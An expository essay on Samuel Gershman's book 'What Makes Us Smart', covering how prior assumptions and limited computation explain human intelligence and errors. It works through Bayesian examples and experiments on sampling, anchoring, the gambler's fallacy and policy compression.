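# Samuel Gershman's "What Makes Us Smart" (2021) and its lessons for AI

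## The book's puzzle, its argument in outline and its reception

In *What Makes Us Smart* (2021), the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman argues that human intelligence and many human errors both come from two sources, the assumptions a mind holds before it sees any data and the shortcuts it has to take because its time, energy and memory are limited. Princeton University Press published the book in October 2021 with the subtitle *The Computational Logic of Human Cognition*. Its argument applies to any system that learns from limited data with limited resources, including machines.

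Gershman is a professor in Harvard's psychology department and its Center for Brain Science. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he earned a doctorate at Princeton and then worked at MIT under Joshua Tenenbaum and Nancy Kanwisher. His laboratory looks for the computational principles behind intelligence, and its subjects include human collaboration, the brain chemical dopamine and learning in single-celled organisms.

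### Smart and stupid at once

AI researchers often treat people as the benchmark of intelligence, while psychologists have long shown how "stupid" people are. Gershman described the puzzle this way in *On Cellular Complexity and the Future of Biological Intelligence* (2025), an interview with Yohan John, the science writer at Harvard's Kempner Institute, and said that reconciling the two views had always perplexed him.

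The book's introduction, *Are We Smart?*, begins by listing people's failures and successes. People see things that aren't there, miss things in front of them, forget events, remember events that never happened, and are still overconfident. Yet they also come close to the best possible performance in motor control, perception, prediction, communication and even logical reasoning. The same behaviour sometimes counts as evidence both for and against rationality, depending on the researcher's theory, and this is more puzzling than the mixed record itself. Gershman quotes the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who noticed that people's errors often seem to break the same rules of inference that produce their greatest successes.

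Computers sharpen the puzzle. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that statistical formulas typically beat the intuitive judgments of clinical psychologists, and later studies extended the result to other fields. Yet when the program AlphaGo defeated the Go master Lee Sedol, Lee could get up, talk to reporters, go home and cook dinner, and AlphaGo could do none of this. Gershman concludes that evolution fitted human brains for breadth over depth: people solve a great many problems approximately and few precisely. (The machines in this comparison are those of 2021 and earlier, and so are the AI failures he lists beside it.)

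### Two principles and a formula

Gershman's first principle is inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses, or candidate explanations, over others before it sees the data. A learner needs this bias because a huge and possibly infinite number of hypotheses will fit any finite set of observations. But the learner will make errors when the bias is wrong.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. It starts from the prior, the probability a learner gives a hypothesis before seeing the data, and yields the posterior, the probability the learner gives it afterwards. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*:

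P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) ÷ [the sum of the same product over every hypothesis considered]

Suppose a kitchen light fails to come on, and the cause is either a dead bulb or a power cut. Bulbs die more often than the power fails, so the dead bulb gets a prior of 0.9 and the power cut 0.1. Then the person at the switch notices that the refrigerator is silent. The probability of silence is 1 if the power is out. If only the bulb has died, the refrigerator still has power, but say its motor rests half the time, which makes the probability of silence 0.5. Multiplying each prior by the probability of silence gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the bulb and 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for the power cut. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.55, gives posteriors of about 0.82 and 0.18. The silence has nearly doubled the probability of a power cut, but a dead bulb is still more likely.

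During a storm, the same person in the same kitchen might assign each explanation a prior of 0.5. The products become 0.25 and 0.5, and the probability of a power cut rises to 0.67. The observation is the same, but the conclusion is reversed. Neither calculation included a third explanation, a tripped circuit breaker. Leaving it out amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. The omission kept the problem small enough to solve, but it guarantees a wrong answer whenever the breaker has tripped.

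The second principle is approximation bias. Any system that draws inferences and makes decisions with limited resources must approximate, and its approximations err in systematic ways. The sum in Bayes' rule needs a term for every hypothesis. Two hypotheses require one addition, but thirty yes-or-no facts about a house combine into more than a billion possible states. A person in a hurry who considers only the bulb and finds that it fits will feel certain when 82 percent confidence was warranted.

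More time to think reduces errors of calculation but not errors caused by a bad prior, which remain even when the calculation is flawless.

### Trade-off or kluge

Gershman rejects the view that human errors are haphazard "hacks" or "kluges", an engineering term for clumsy fixes that somehow work. The best-known statement of that view is *Kluge*, in which the psychologist Gary Marcus (2008) describes the mind as a "clumsy, cobbled-together contraption". Marcus argues that evolution can only tinker with structures that already exist. For example, in Publishers Weekly's summary of his argument, memory developed in our prehuman ancestors for immediacy rather than accuracy, and people live with the result. In *Swirling synapses*, a review for Times Higher Education, Siegal (2008) noticed a tension between the book's jacket, which defines a kluge as surprisingly effective, and Marcus's thesis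 that the mind is unreliable and routinely mistaken.

Both accounts predict that people will make mistakes, so a list of mistakes cannot decide between them. The essay *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* (2026) distinguishes four things an apparent flaw might be: a clumsy leftover of evolutionary history (a kluge), an adaptation that only looks odd, a drawback of something useful elsewhere, or a habit that was useful before the environment changed. The essay argues that Marcus is too quick to treat errors as kluges. He judges human memory against a computer's, which retrieves each item directly by its address. Such a memory uses resources for storage, and searching a perfect record takes time. A learner that only memorises also generalises badly. The essay adds that many of the experiments Marcus relied on have since failed to replicate, so some of the supposed errors need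 no explanation.

Gershman's thesis belongs mostly under the third heading, costs that come with benefits. It also predicts that an artificial system built to work well under the same limits should make recognisably human errors. The kluge view gives little reason to expect this, because it treats errors as accidents of human ancestry. Both views can still be true of different errors, or even of the same one. A brain with an awkward inherited layout may use that layout very efficiently, and evolutionary history may have determined which constraints it has to work under. Gershman has to show that his principles account for a wide range of errors without a new explanation for each. He sets himself this test in the introduction, in response to the worry that such explanations are "just-so" stories.

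### The 2015 article behind the book

Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum published the trade-off argument six years before the book, in *Computational rationality* (2015), a review article in the journal *Science*. The article begins with a driver on the way to an important presentation who sees a traffic jam ahead and has seconds to decide whether to take the last exit. The driver cannot compare every way the two routes might turn out, and so must also decide how much to think about the choice.

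The article rests on three ideas. First, intelligent agents form beliefs and plan actions so as to maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probability. Second, calculating expected utility exactly is often infeasible, so a sensible agent approximates it and takes into account the time and resources that computing uses. Third, the agent, or the evolution or engineering that shaped it, can fit the method of approximation to the situation. Gershman and colleagues call this approach computational rationality; it is also known as resource rationality. In the simplest case they draw, each further moment of thought improves the decision by less than the one before, while the harm from delay grows steadily. The agent should stop when the harm from another moment's delay would outweigh the improvement in the decision. In one of their examples, a program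 for emergency medicine kept refining its estimate of a patient's condition until the expected value of more computation fell to zero, and then recommended treatment.

Gershman and colleagues offer this as a way to resolve a long dispute in psychology. From the 1950s, psychologists modelled people as "intuitive statisticians". In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers including Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found systematic fallacies in people's reasoning, and some psychologists turned to rules of thumb instead of probability theory to explain it. The success of probabilistic methods in AI then revived the older idea. Gershman and colleagues argue that fallacies may be a natural consequence of a brain computing rationally with limited resources.

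Most readers stumble at the last word of "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped" because they have taken "brought" as the main verb. The sentence is grammatical and means that the woman to whom someone brought the sandwich tripped. An exact Bayesian reader would track the probability of both interpretations and switch when it reached "tripped." A reader that relies on sampling, estimating probabilities from a few randomly drawn possibilities, can lose the unlikely interpretation early and be unable to switch to it later. Simulated readers with only 20 samples often failed this way.

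The article acknowledges a weak point in its argument, which depends on the brain having some way to weigh the effort its own thinking takes. The evidence cited in 2015 was encouraging but came from narrow tasks. For instance, people traded reward against mental effort consistently when choosing between two tasks, and they picked sensible strategies for sorting lists. The article also admits that a unifying theory was still mostly to be developed. McCorduck's *Identifying The Principles, Perhaps The Laws, Of Intelligence*, published on the website Edge in December 2015, called the article the most important news of the year and compared its ambition to Newton's.

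The book does more than expand the 2015 paper. The paper centres on limited computation, and its three ideas do not include inductive bias. The book adds limited data as a separate principle and puts it first.

### How the chapters divide the work

Gershman's book has thirteen chapters in 205 pages. The second, after the introduction, is "Rational illusions", where Gershman promises to explain why a learner must constrain its hypotheses in advance. The third, "Structure and origins of inductive bias", is the only one with a principle in its title. The next four are "Learning from others", "Good questions", "How to never be wrong" and "Seeing patterns". The eighth is "Are we consistent?" and the ninth is "Celestial teapots and flying spaghetti monsters", named after two stock figures in arguments over religious belief. The last four are "The frugal brain", "Language design", "The uses of randomness"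 and a conclusion that repeats the book's title.

The chapter titles suggest that inductive bias dominates the earlier chapters and scarce resources the later ones, and that the shift probably comes at "The frugal brain". This is not certain, because titles such as "Are we consistent?" would suit either principle. Gershman's published papers are a better guide to the details of the argument.

### Reception

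The warmest praise for the book comes from the publisher's endorsements, which the blog post *What Makes Us Smart? 2 principles* reprints. Melanie Mitchell calls the book essential reading for anyone who wants to understand intelligence better. Nick Chater praises its tour of deep questions about the mind, and Wei Ji Ma considers it compelling testimony to the power of rational theories in real-world decisions. Peter Dayan calls it a "compelling defense of the seeming impurities of our reason". Tom Griffiths recommends it as an easy way into the field's deep problems, with "maybe even some of the answers".

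Several of these distinguished readers were hardly neutral. Dayan had written a paper with Gershman in 2011, Chater co-wrote the book *Bayesian Rationality*, and Griffiths co-wrote the work that the *Science* article cites for its central claim about fallacies. Their praise shows that the book represents its school well, but it is weaker evidence that the book would persuade someone outside that school.

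The book has received less independent coverage. Rapala (2022) reviewed it in the *International Social Science Review*, and Robert Tosswill conducted a podcast interview about it for New Books Network.

The most substantial outside response is Henrich and Muthukrishna's *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), an article that borrows the book's title but attributes human cleverness to culture. Henrich and Muthukrishna place Gershman among the "Great Brain" theorists, who in their view explain cleverness by the algorithms or raw power of individual brains. They argue that people mostly learn from others what earlier generations worked out, and that inventions mostly recombine ideas already in circulation, which is why several people often invent the same thing independently. One study they cite matched American patents with census data from 1880 to 1940. Counties with more people produced more patents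 per head, and the effect was larger where the population was more diverse. People with the same surname also produced more patents when they lived in more diverse counties.

This criticism only partly applies to Gershman. Henrich and Muthukrishna are explaining innovation and the success of a species, whereas he is explaining why one mind, given some evidence, gets things right or wrong. They even cite him with apparent approval on the Bayesian origins of biases. But the objection does apply to the first principle. If people take most of their assumptions from their culture, Bayes' rule describes what an individual does with a prior but doesn't explain where the prior came from. Gershman plainly saw this question, since he has chapters on the origins of inductive bias and on learning from others.

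Henrich and Muthukrishna also mention in passing that researchers have studied human irrationality almost exclusively in people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. This point may be harder to answer. If an error follows inevitably from the limits of the human brain, it should appear in every society, and such a narrow sample cannot show that it does.

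## How prior assumptions make learning possible and lead it astray

### Why a learner needs assumptions

Suppose someone wants to learn which mushrooms in a wood are safe to eat and can check only three things: whether the cap is red, whether it has spots and whether the stem has a ring. Three yes-or-no features make 8 kinds of mushroom. A rule for eating them marks each kind safe or unsafe, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. An expert then labels four of the eight kinds. Each label halves the number of rules that fit, which leaves 16. For any unlabelled kind, 8 of those rules mark it safe and 8 mark it unsafe. A learner that began by treating all 256 rules as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the other four kinds. Even after seven labels, two rules would remain, one marking the eighth kind safe and the other marking it unsafe.

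A learner with no inductive biases can memorise but can't generalise. More generally, Gershman writes in the book's introduction that the weaker a learner's inductive biases, the more uncertain it will be about the correct hypothesis.

Another learner assumes that a single feature determines whether a mushroom is safe. It considers only six rules: safe if red, safe if not red, and the same pair for spots and for rings. The expert first labels a mushroom with none of these features safe, which leaves three rules (not red, no spots, no ring). The expert then labels a mushroom safe that has spots and a ring but isn't red, which leaves only "safe if not red". After two examples, this learner can classify six kinds of mushroom it has never seen.

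But the true rule might combine features. Say a mushroom is safe when spots and ring are both present or both absent. The expert's two examples also fit this rule, but the learner is now wrong about four of the six remaining kinds, which is worse than guessing, and would eat two of the poisonous ones. If the expert then labels 001 unsafe, none of the learner's six rules fits, and it has no others to consider because it gave the remaining 250 a prior of zero.

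A more cautious learner could give the six simple rules a combined prior of 0.9 and split the remaining 0.1 equally among the other rules. After the same two examples, it would be about 86 percent sure of "safe if not red". When the contrary label arrived, it could drop that rule and keep the 32 that still fit, but these are all equally likely, so it would again know nothing about the unlabelled mushrooms. A learner with a soft bias can recover from a wrong assumption, but it needs another assumption before it can generalise again.

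### Illusions as the price of a good prior

Vision has a similar problem, because many different movements could produce the same blurred signal. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, proposed that the visual system assumes slow movements are more common than fast ones. This would explain why a faint pattern seems to drift more slowly than a bold one moving at the same speed.

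A short formula shows how this works. Gershman, in *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching slides on the Bayesian brain, gives the best estimate of a quantity when both the prior and the noise in the signal follow bell curves:

estimate = *w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × prior mean

*w* = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + signal variance)

Variance measures how widely values scatter. A noisy signal has a high variance, so it gets little weight. Under the slow-speed assumption the prior mean is zero, so the estimate is *w* times the signal. Suppose the velocities of objects, counting leftward motion as negative, have a variance of 16, and one object is moving right at 8 degrees per second. In good light the signal has a variance of 4, *w* is 0.8, and the object appears on average to move at 6.4 degrees per second. In dim light the signal variance rises to 16, *w* falls to 0.5, and the same object appears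 on average to move at 4.

In dim light, the weighted estimate is more accurate on average than the raw signal. It cuts the average squared error from 16 to 8 across all the objects the viewer meets. For the object moving at 8, however, the squared error rises to 20. The weighting that lets the viewer see most things more accurately also makes fast things harder to judge.

Weiss and colleagues used the same prior to explain illusions of direction, such as a thin, faint rhombus that moves sideways but seems to move diagonally. This supports the account, because they did not need a new assumption for each illusion.

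Some illusions go against prior expectations. Larger things usually weigh more, yet when two objects have the same mass, people judge the smaller one to be heavier. A simple weighted average of expectation and evidence predicts the opposite. Gershman argues that Bayesian estimates can move away from the most common values if large magnitudes are rare and the senses register them less precisely. A medium signal is then more likely to be an inaccurate reading of something large than of something small, and this can outweigh the pull of the prior. He checks these conditions for the fineness of detail in visual images, not for weight, so the slides show that such an illusion is possible for a Bayesian observer but don't explain the weight illusion itself.

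### How a belief survives contrary evidence

The book's sixth chapter shares its title with an earlier article, *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), and the argument here comes from the article. It starts from a problem familiar to philosophers of science. Nobody can test a belief in isolation, because it takes supporting assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses, to turn a belief into a prediction. When the prediction fails, the belief or at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

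Astronomers met this problem with Uranus, whose orbit did not follow the path that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. Suppose an astronomer gave Newton's theory, the core belief, a probability of 0.9. The auxiliary hypothesis that no unknown planet was disturbing Uranus got 0.5, independently of the first. The orbit shows that the two can't both be true. Bayes' rule strikes out that combination and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

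| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Newton right, no unknown planet | 0.45 | 0 |
| Newton right, unknown planet | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Newton wrong, no unknown planet | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Newton wrong, unknown planet | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The probability of Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.82, while that of the auxiliary hypothesis falls from 0.5 to 0.09. The auxiliary falls further because the astronomer was less sure of it to begin with, so keeping Newton's theory is not stubbornness. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently calculated that an unseen planet would account for the irregularities, and a year later astronomers found Neptune.

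For a core belief *h*, an auxiliary *a* and an observation *d* that rules out only their combination, Gershman takes the general formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*h*) × [1 − P(*a* | *h*)] ÷ [1 − P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*)]

Here P(*a* | *h*) is the probability of the auxiliary if the core belief is true. If the astronomer had been 99 percent sure that there was no unknown planet, the probability of Newton's theory would have fallen to 0.08. The replacement assumption must also fit the facts. In the formula, every surviving combination predicts the observation perfectly. If Newtonian gravity plus an unknown planet had only a 10 percent chance of producing the observed orbit, and the other combinations still predicted it perfectly, the theory's probability would have fallen to 0.31.

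Gershman argues that people's everyday theories tend to meet this condition, because people expect causes to be few and to work reliably. In one experiment he cites, people invented concepts for numbers from 1 to 1,000, and 83 percent of the concepts covered at most a fifth of the numbers. In another, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. However, he also notes a study that found a preference for reliable causes but not for few causes.

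A belief becomes less credible when each failed prediction needs a new excuse. If every failure calls into question a new auxiliary assumption with a probability of 0.5, the probability of the core belief falls from 0.9 to 0.82, then to 0.69, 0.53 and 0.36. Gershman's example is Holocaust denial. Deniers have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they say the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why immigration statistics disagree, and if they say the statistics are false, they have to explain why anyone falsified them. Separate excuses like these should make the belief improbable.

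Distrusting a source is a much easier way to protect a core belief. Suppose the auxiliary hypothesis is that a newspaper is reliable, and the paper reports something that contradicts the core belief. In the calculation, anyone who keeps the core belief has already concluded that the paper is unreliable, so the probability of the belief stays at 0.82 however many more reports appear. Each step obeys Bayes' rule, yet the newspaper's reports can no longer correct the belief even if it is false. Gershman describes campaigns against climate science and the tobacco industry's attacks on health research in similar terms, as working by undermining trust in the whole instrument of measurement so that they don't have to dispute each finding.

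Blaming the auxiliary is reasonable when other evidence supports the core belief's high probability and somebody can check the replacement assumption separately, as astronomers did with a telescope. The formula gives the same result whether or not evidence justifies a prior of 0.9, and even a justified prior can mislead. Le Verrier later proposed a second unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and he died convinced that it existed. Several astronomers reported seeing it. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit without another planet, so this time Newton's theory was at fault.

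A 2018 experiment by Dorfman, Bhui, Hughes and Gershman tested whether people reason this way. Players chose between two mines that yielded gold or rocks. Some players knew that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace a mine's contents with gold, and others knew that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. With the tycoon, gold may not have come from the mine but rocks always did, so players should learn more from rocks. With the bandit, they should learn more from gold. Players' learning shifted in the predicted direction, although they also tended to learn more from good outcomes overall.

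Gershman concedes that motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they want to believe, could explain many of the other cases he collects. He reports that people who thought they ranked near the bottom in intelligence or attractiveness were willing to pay to avoid learning their true rank. This suggests motivated reasoning, because people who merely distrusted the feedback could have ignored it for free.

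### A disputed test: the gambler's fallacy

People commit the gambler's fallacy when they think a random event is less likely because it has happened recently, for example when they expect black after a run of red at roulette. A wrong prior could easily produce this error. If a bag holds ten red and ten blue balls, and someone draws three red ones without putting them back, the chance that the next ball is blue rises from 50 to 59 percent. The mistake is to apply the same reasoning to roulette, where past spins don't affect the next one.

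In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (2024), the MIT philosopher Kevin Dorst proposed a subtler route to the fallacy. In his account, ideal learners start out unsure whether a process tends to repeat itself or to switch, and then watch one that does neither. They rule out the "streaky" hypotheses faster than the "switchy" ones, so most of them expect too many switches even while they converge on the truth.

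Both explanations attribute the error to what people believe about probabilities. Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025) tested this in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*. Earlier studies had either asked people to name the next outcome without asking for its probability, or used sequences whose events were not independent, as with the bag. The new study consisted of five preregistered experiments, each with 150 American adults. Every participant saw 18 sequences of coloured balls. Participants who named the next colour showed the fallacy, but those who gave probabilities for truly independent sequences did not show it reliably. The researchers also could not reproduce the named colours by drawing at random from the stated probabilities. They concluded that the fallacy arises when people settle on an answer, not in their reasoning about probability.

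Other researchers soon challenged this conclusion using the same data. van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results and agreed that the two kinds of answer differ, but they also found strong evidence of the fallacy in the probabilities. Participants expected a switch based on the last ball alone, and more strongly as a streak grew longer. A second reanalysis, *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, reached the same conclusion and found that versions of two probabilistic models fitted both kinds of answer reasonably well.

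A false belief about random sequences therefore remains a good explanation, though having to pick a colour may distort people's answers further. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (Rao and Hastie, 2023) also traces such judgments to people's ideas about what generates a sequence. In its six experiments, the generator was a mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market. The 2025 data cannot show where the belief comes from. Nor can they show whether it is universal, which was the worry Henrich and Muthukrishna raised, because all 750 participants lived in the United States.

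### Can flexible priors explain anything?

Suppose a psychologist finds that people hold a belief with probability 0.82 after seeing contrary evidence. Prior probabilities of 0.9 for the belief and 0.5 for the auxiliary hypothesis would produce this result. So would 0.95 and 0.76, or 0.85 and 0.21. A theorist who chooses these numbers after seeing the result can fit almost any result and then call the behaviour rational.

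Matt Jones and Bradley Love raised this objection in 2011, arguing that many Bayesian models of the mind are too loosely tied to measurements of the environment or of mental processes. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called such models "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, because their success often depended on priors and other assumptions chosen to fit the data. Gary Marcus, who wrote *Kluge*, made a similar complaint with Ernest Davis in 2013.

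One reply is the test Gershman sets himself in the book's introduction, that the same few principles must explain unrelated errors. He says there that he is not trying to prove the mind is optimal. The test is fair, but it is easier to meet than it sounds, because a theorist can count "people have priors" as a single principle and still tailor the prior to each error. The slow-speed account does well because one prior explains several illusions. The account of stubborn beliefs does less well. It explains optimism with a strong prior that one is talented, but it needs a second strong prior, that other people are good underneath, to explain why observers forgive bad behaviour.

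Gershman gives a better reply in the 2018 article, where he argues that Bayesian models predict how beliefs change, whatever those beliefs are. If an experimenter measures or imposes the prior and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule allows only one posterior. Someone who starts with priors of 0.9 and 0.5 must end with a posterior of 0.82, and any other answer counts against the model. The mine experiment came close to such a test by telling players which auxiliary to consider. Gershman acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically studied the wider account of stubborn beliefs.

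When researchers supply the probabilities, people's judgments depart from exact Bayesian reasoning. In a standard task, people learn the contents of two urns and the probability that each is in use, then see a ball and judge which urn it came from. If urn A starts at 0.4 and the ball is three times as likely to come from A as from B, the right answer is 0.67. Someone who gave the evidence half its proper weight would say 0.54. Gershman reports in his lecture that people err in this direction, using the prior almost correctly but responding too weakly to the evidence.

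This shows that the claim is testable, which answers the objection that it could never be proved wrong. But Gershman attributes the weak response to the mental effort of changing one's mind, and so to limited computation, rather than treating the failure as a refutation. He may well be right, but this gives the theory a second adjustable part. Researchers can now attribute a wrong answer to either an unusual prior or a demanding calculation. Unless they measure at least one of these independently, the two principles together are harder to refute than either alone.

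## How limited time and memory produce systematic errors

### Too many hypotheses to weigh

The sum in Bayes' rule soon takes too much time and memory to compute, because the number of hypotheses grows much faster than the number of things they describe. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that there are more than 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups, and more than 3 million ways in which six variables could cause one another. People therefore settle everyday questions, such as why a car won't start, without comparing every possible explanation.

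Sampling replaces the sum with a count of random draws. The reasoner draws a few hypotheses, with more probable ones more likely to come up, and estimates each one's probability from its share of the draws. With enough draws the estimate approaches the exact posterior, but with only a few it can be far off.

Some of the evidence that people reason from only a few samples comes from how their answers vary. In one study, people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the Bayesian one, but individual answers differed, and the share of people who gave each answer roughly matched its posterior probability. Vul and colleagues infer that each person drew only a few samples from the posterior. The answers could also vary this way if each person remembered a different handful of cakes, so the evidence is only suggestive.

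### Why one sample can be enough

Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel, and the evidence implies a 70 percent chance that the bridge is faster. A driver who calculates exactly always takes the bridge and is right 70 percent of the time. A second driver imagines one possible state of the traffic and takes whichever route is faster in it. This driver picks the bridge 70 percent of the time and the tunnel 30 percent, and so is right 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A third driver imagines three states of the traffic and takes the route that is faster in most of them. This driver picks the bridge 78.4 percent of the time and is right 61 percent of the time.

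Now suppose someone faces a long series of choices like this one. Acting on each choice takes ten seconds, drawing each sample takes one, and calculating exactly takes five.

| Method | Right | Seconds per choice | Right choices per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 10 | 180 |
| One sample | 58% | 11 | 190 |
| Majority of three | 61% | 13 | 170 |
| Exact calculation | 70% | 15 | 168 |

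Taking one sample does better than exact calculation, which would do better only if it took less than about 3.3 seconds. In a problem with millions of hypotheses, exact calculation would take far longer than five seconds.

This result assumes that a wrong choice loses only time. If each mistake instead cancels out one right choice, five samples do better than one or three, and an exact calculation would be best if it really took five seconds. Extra samples also help most when the probability is close to 0.7, as it is here. Vul and colleagues averaged over every level of difficulty, from a coin toss to a certainty. Even with that penalty for mistakes, they found that one sample was best whenever carrying out a choice took less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. On average across those levels, one sample is right 67 percent of the time and exact calculation 75 percent, so the first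 sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

### Where the samples come from

These calculations assume that the reasoner can draw hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities, which seems to require the impossible sum again. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, avoid the sum with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method. The method starts at one hypothesis and proposes another. If the new hypothesis is more probable, the chain moves to it. If it is less probable, the chain moves with a probability equal to the new hypothesis's probability divided by the old one's, and otherwise stays and counts the old hypothesis again. Each step uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the sum over all hypotheses cancels out.

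In the kitchen with the silent refrigerator, multiplying the prior by the evidence gave 0.45 for a dead bulb and 0.10 for a power cut. A chain at "power cut" therefore always moves to "dead bulb", while a chain at "dead bulb" moves to "power cut" with probability 0.10 ÷ 0.45, or 0.22. In the long run the chain spends 82 percent of its time at "dead bulb", the same probability that Bayes' rule gave.

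A short chain of samples is biased toward its starting point. Suppose the correct probability of a power cut is 0.18. After three samples, chains that start at "power cut" give an average estimate of 0.41, while chains that start at "dead bulb" give 0.13. After thirty samples, the averages are 0.20 and 0.18. So a person in a hurry may overestimate the chance of a power cut because somebody mentioned one.

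Psychologists call this pattern anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman rigged a wheel to stop at 10 or 65 and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People who saw it stop at 10 gave lower estimates than those who saw it stop at 65, although the wheel was obviously irrelevant to the question.

However, sampling is not always fast. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, point out that finding even a nearly best explanation is NP-hard, so computer scientists know of no method that stays fast on every large problem of this kind. Some problems have a structure that lets samplers run quickly, such as a sparse enough network of causes. So anyone who proposes that the brain uses sampling also needs to show that everyday problems have such a structure.

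### How examples shift a probability judgment

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the sampling account with a guessing game. Participants imagined that a friend was looking at a scene and had named one object in it, such as a table. They then rated, from 0 to 100, the chance that the scene also contained an object beginning with C. Some questions gave no examples of such objects. Others listed typical examples first ("a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object starting with C"), and others listed odd ones (a cannon, a cow and a canoe). All three versions cover the same set of objects, so exact calculation would give the same answer for each.

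In the first experiment, 59 people each answered nine such questions, three of each kind, with 20 seconds per question. Typical examples raised the estimates and odd examples lowered them. Both differences were large compared with chance variation, at about 4.5 and 5 standard errors.

A chain that starts from the listed examples behaves the same way. If it starts at "chair", most alternatives are less probable, so it tends to stay there and keep counting an object that begins with C. If it starts at "cow", almost anything else is more probable in a room with a table, so the chain soon leaves, usually for something that doesn't begin with C, and the estimate falls. Simple anchoring cannot explain both results. The probability of a chair is lower than the probability of some object beginning with C, so people who started from the chair and adjusted upward should not have given higher estimates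 than people who saw no examples.

The researchers gave the model statistics on which objects appear together in a collection of labelled photographs. The model fitted best with six hidden objects in the scene and 230 samples. Because a chain often repeats itself, it visits fewer than 230 different hypotheses, and the researchers say the number is comparable to earlier estimates of one or a few.

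A second experiment, with 180 people, tested whether some words simply sound more probable than others. A cabin and a crosswalk are typical beside a road and odd beside a sink, while the reverse is true of a cup and a coffee maker. Odd examples again lowered the estimates, and which examples had this effect depended on the object the friend had named. But typical examples did not raise the estimates this time.

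The account also implies that people who draw fewer samples should show both effects more strongly. The third experiment cut the time limit to five seconds and paid people to answer fast, and the fourth had them hold three digits in memory while they judged. Both effects appeared again, and the best-fitting number of samples fell from 230 to 170 under time pressure and 110 under memory load. But faster answers strengthened only the effect of typical examples, and memory load strengthened only the effect of odd ones. The fitted number of hidden objects also fell, from six to three under time pressure and two under memory load, so the drop in samples can't be attributed to reduced thinking alone. The experiments give stronger evidence that examples set the starting point than that pressure reduces the number of samples.

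The same sampler also produces several other known biases in simulations of a made-up medical diagnosis. For example, averaging two guesses from one person improves accuracy, but less than averaging guesses from two people. In the model, a person's second chain of samples starts where the first one ended, so the two guesses have similar errors. As Gershman promised, one mechanism explains errors that psychologists had catalogued separately.

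### Why habits save information

People may also economise by limiting how far they change their beliefs, which would explain why they respond weakly to the evidence in the urn task. In the lecture on the Bayesian brain, Gershman derives this weak response from a penalty that grows as a belief moves away from its prior. The best answer under this penalty is Bayes' rule with the evidence term raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 + λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is 1, the evidence gets half its proper weight.

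Policy compression applies a similar idea to actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its complexity is the amount of information about the situation that guides the action, measured in bits. A policy that does the same thing everywhere has a complexity of zero. Lai and Gershman set out the theory in 2021, and Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested it directly. The best policy earns as much reward as possible without exceeding a limit on complexity, and it has this form:

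π(*a* | *s*) ∝ *P*(*a*) × exp[β × *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average reward for taking it there. *P*(*a*) is how often the agent takes the action across all situations. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand values are rescaled into probabilities that add up to 1. β rises with the limit. When β is near zero, the agent follows its overall habits, and when β is large, it takes the action with the highest average reward in that situation.

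For example, an agent might face a machine with three buttons and a light that turns red, green or blue equally often. The left button pays one point on red and on green, the middle button pays one point on blue, and the right button never pays. *P*(*a*) and the policy depend on each other, so they have to be solved together. When exp(β) is 4, *P*(*a*) is 0.78 for the left button, 0.22 for the middle and zero for the right. On blue, the left button then gets a weight of 0.78 × 1 and the middle button 0.22 × 4, so the agent presses the left button 47 percent of the time even though it never pays on blue.

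A learner with the same β but no *P*(*a*) term would press the correct button on blue 67 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the habitual agent. It would also make a sixth of its presses on the useless right-hand button. Over all three colours, it would earn a point on 67 percent of presses, compared with 80 percent for the habitual agent. Both use about 0.2 bits of information about the light, while a perfect policy would need 0.92. The habit causes a predictable error on blue, but it earns more points overall from about the same small amount of information.

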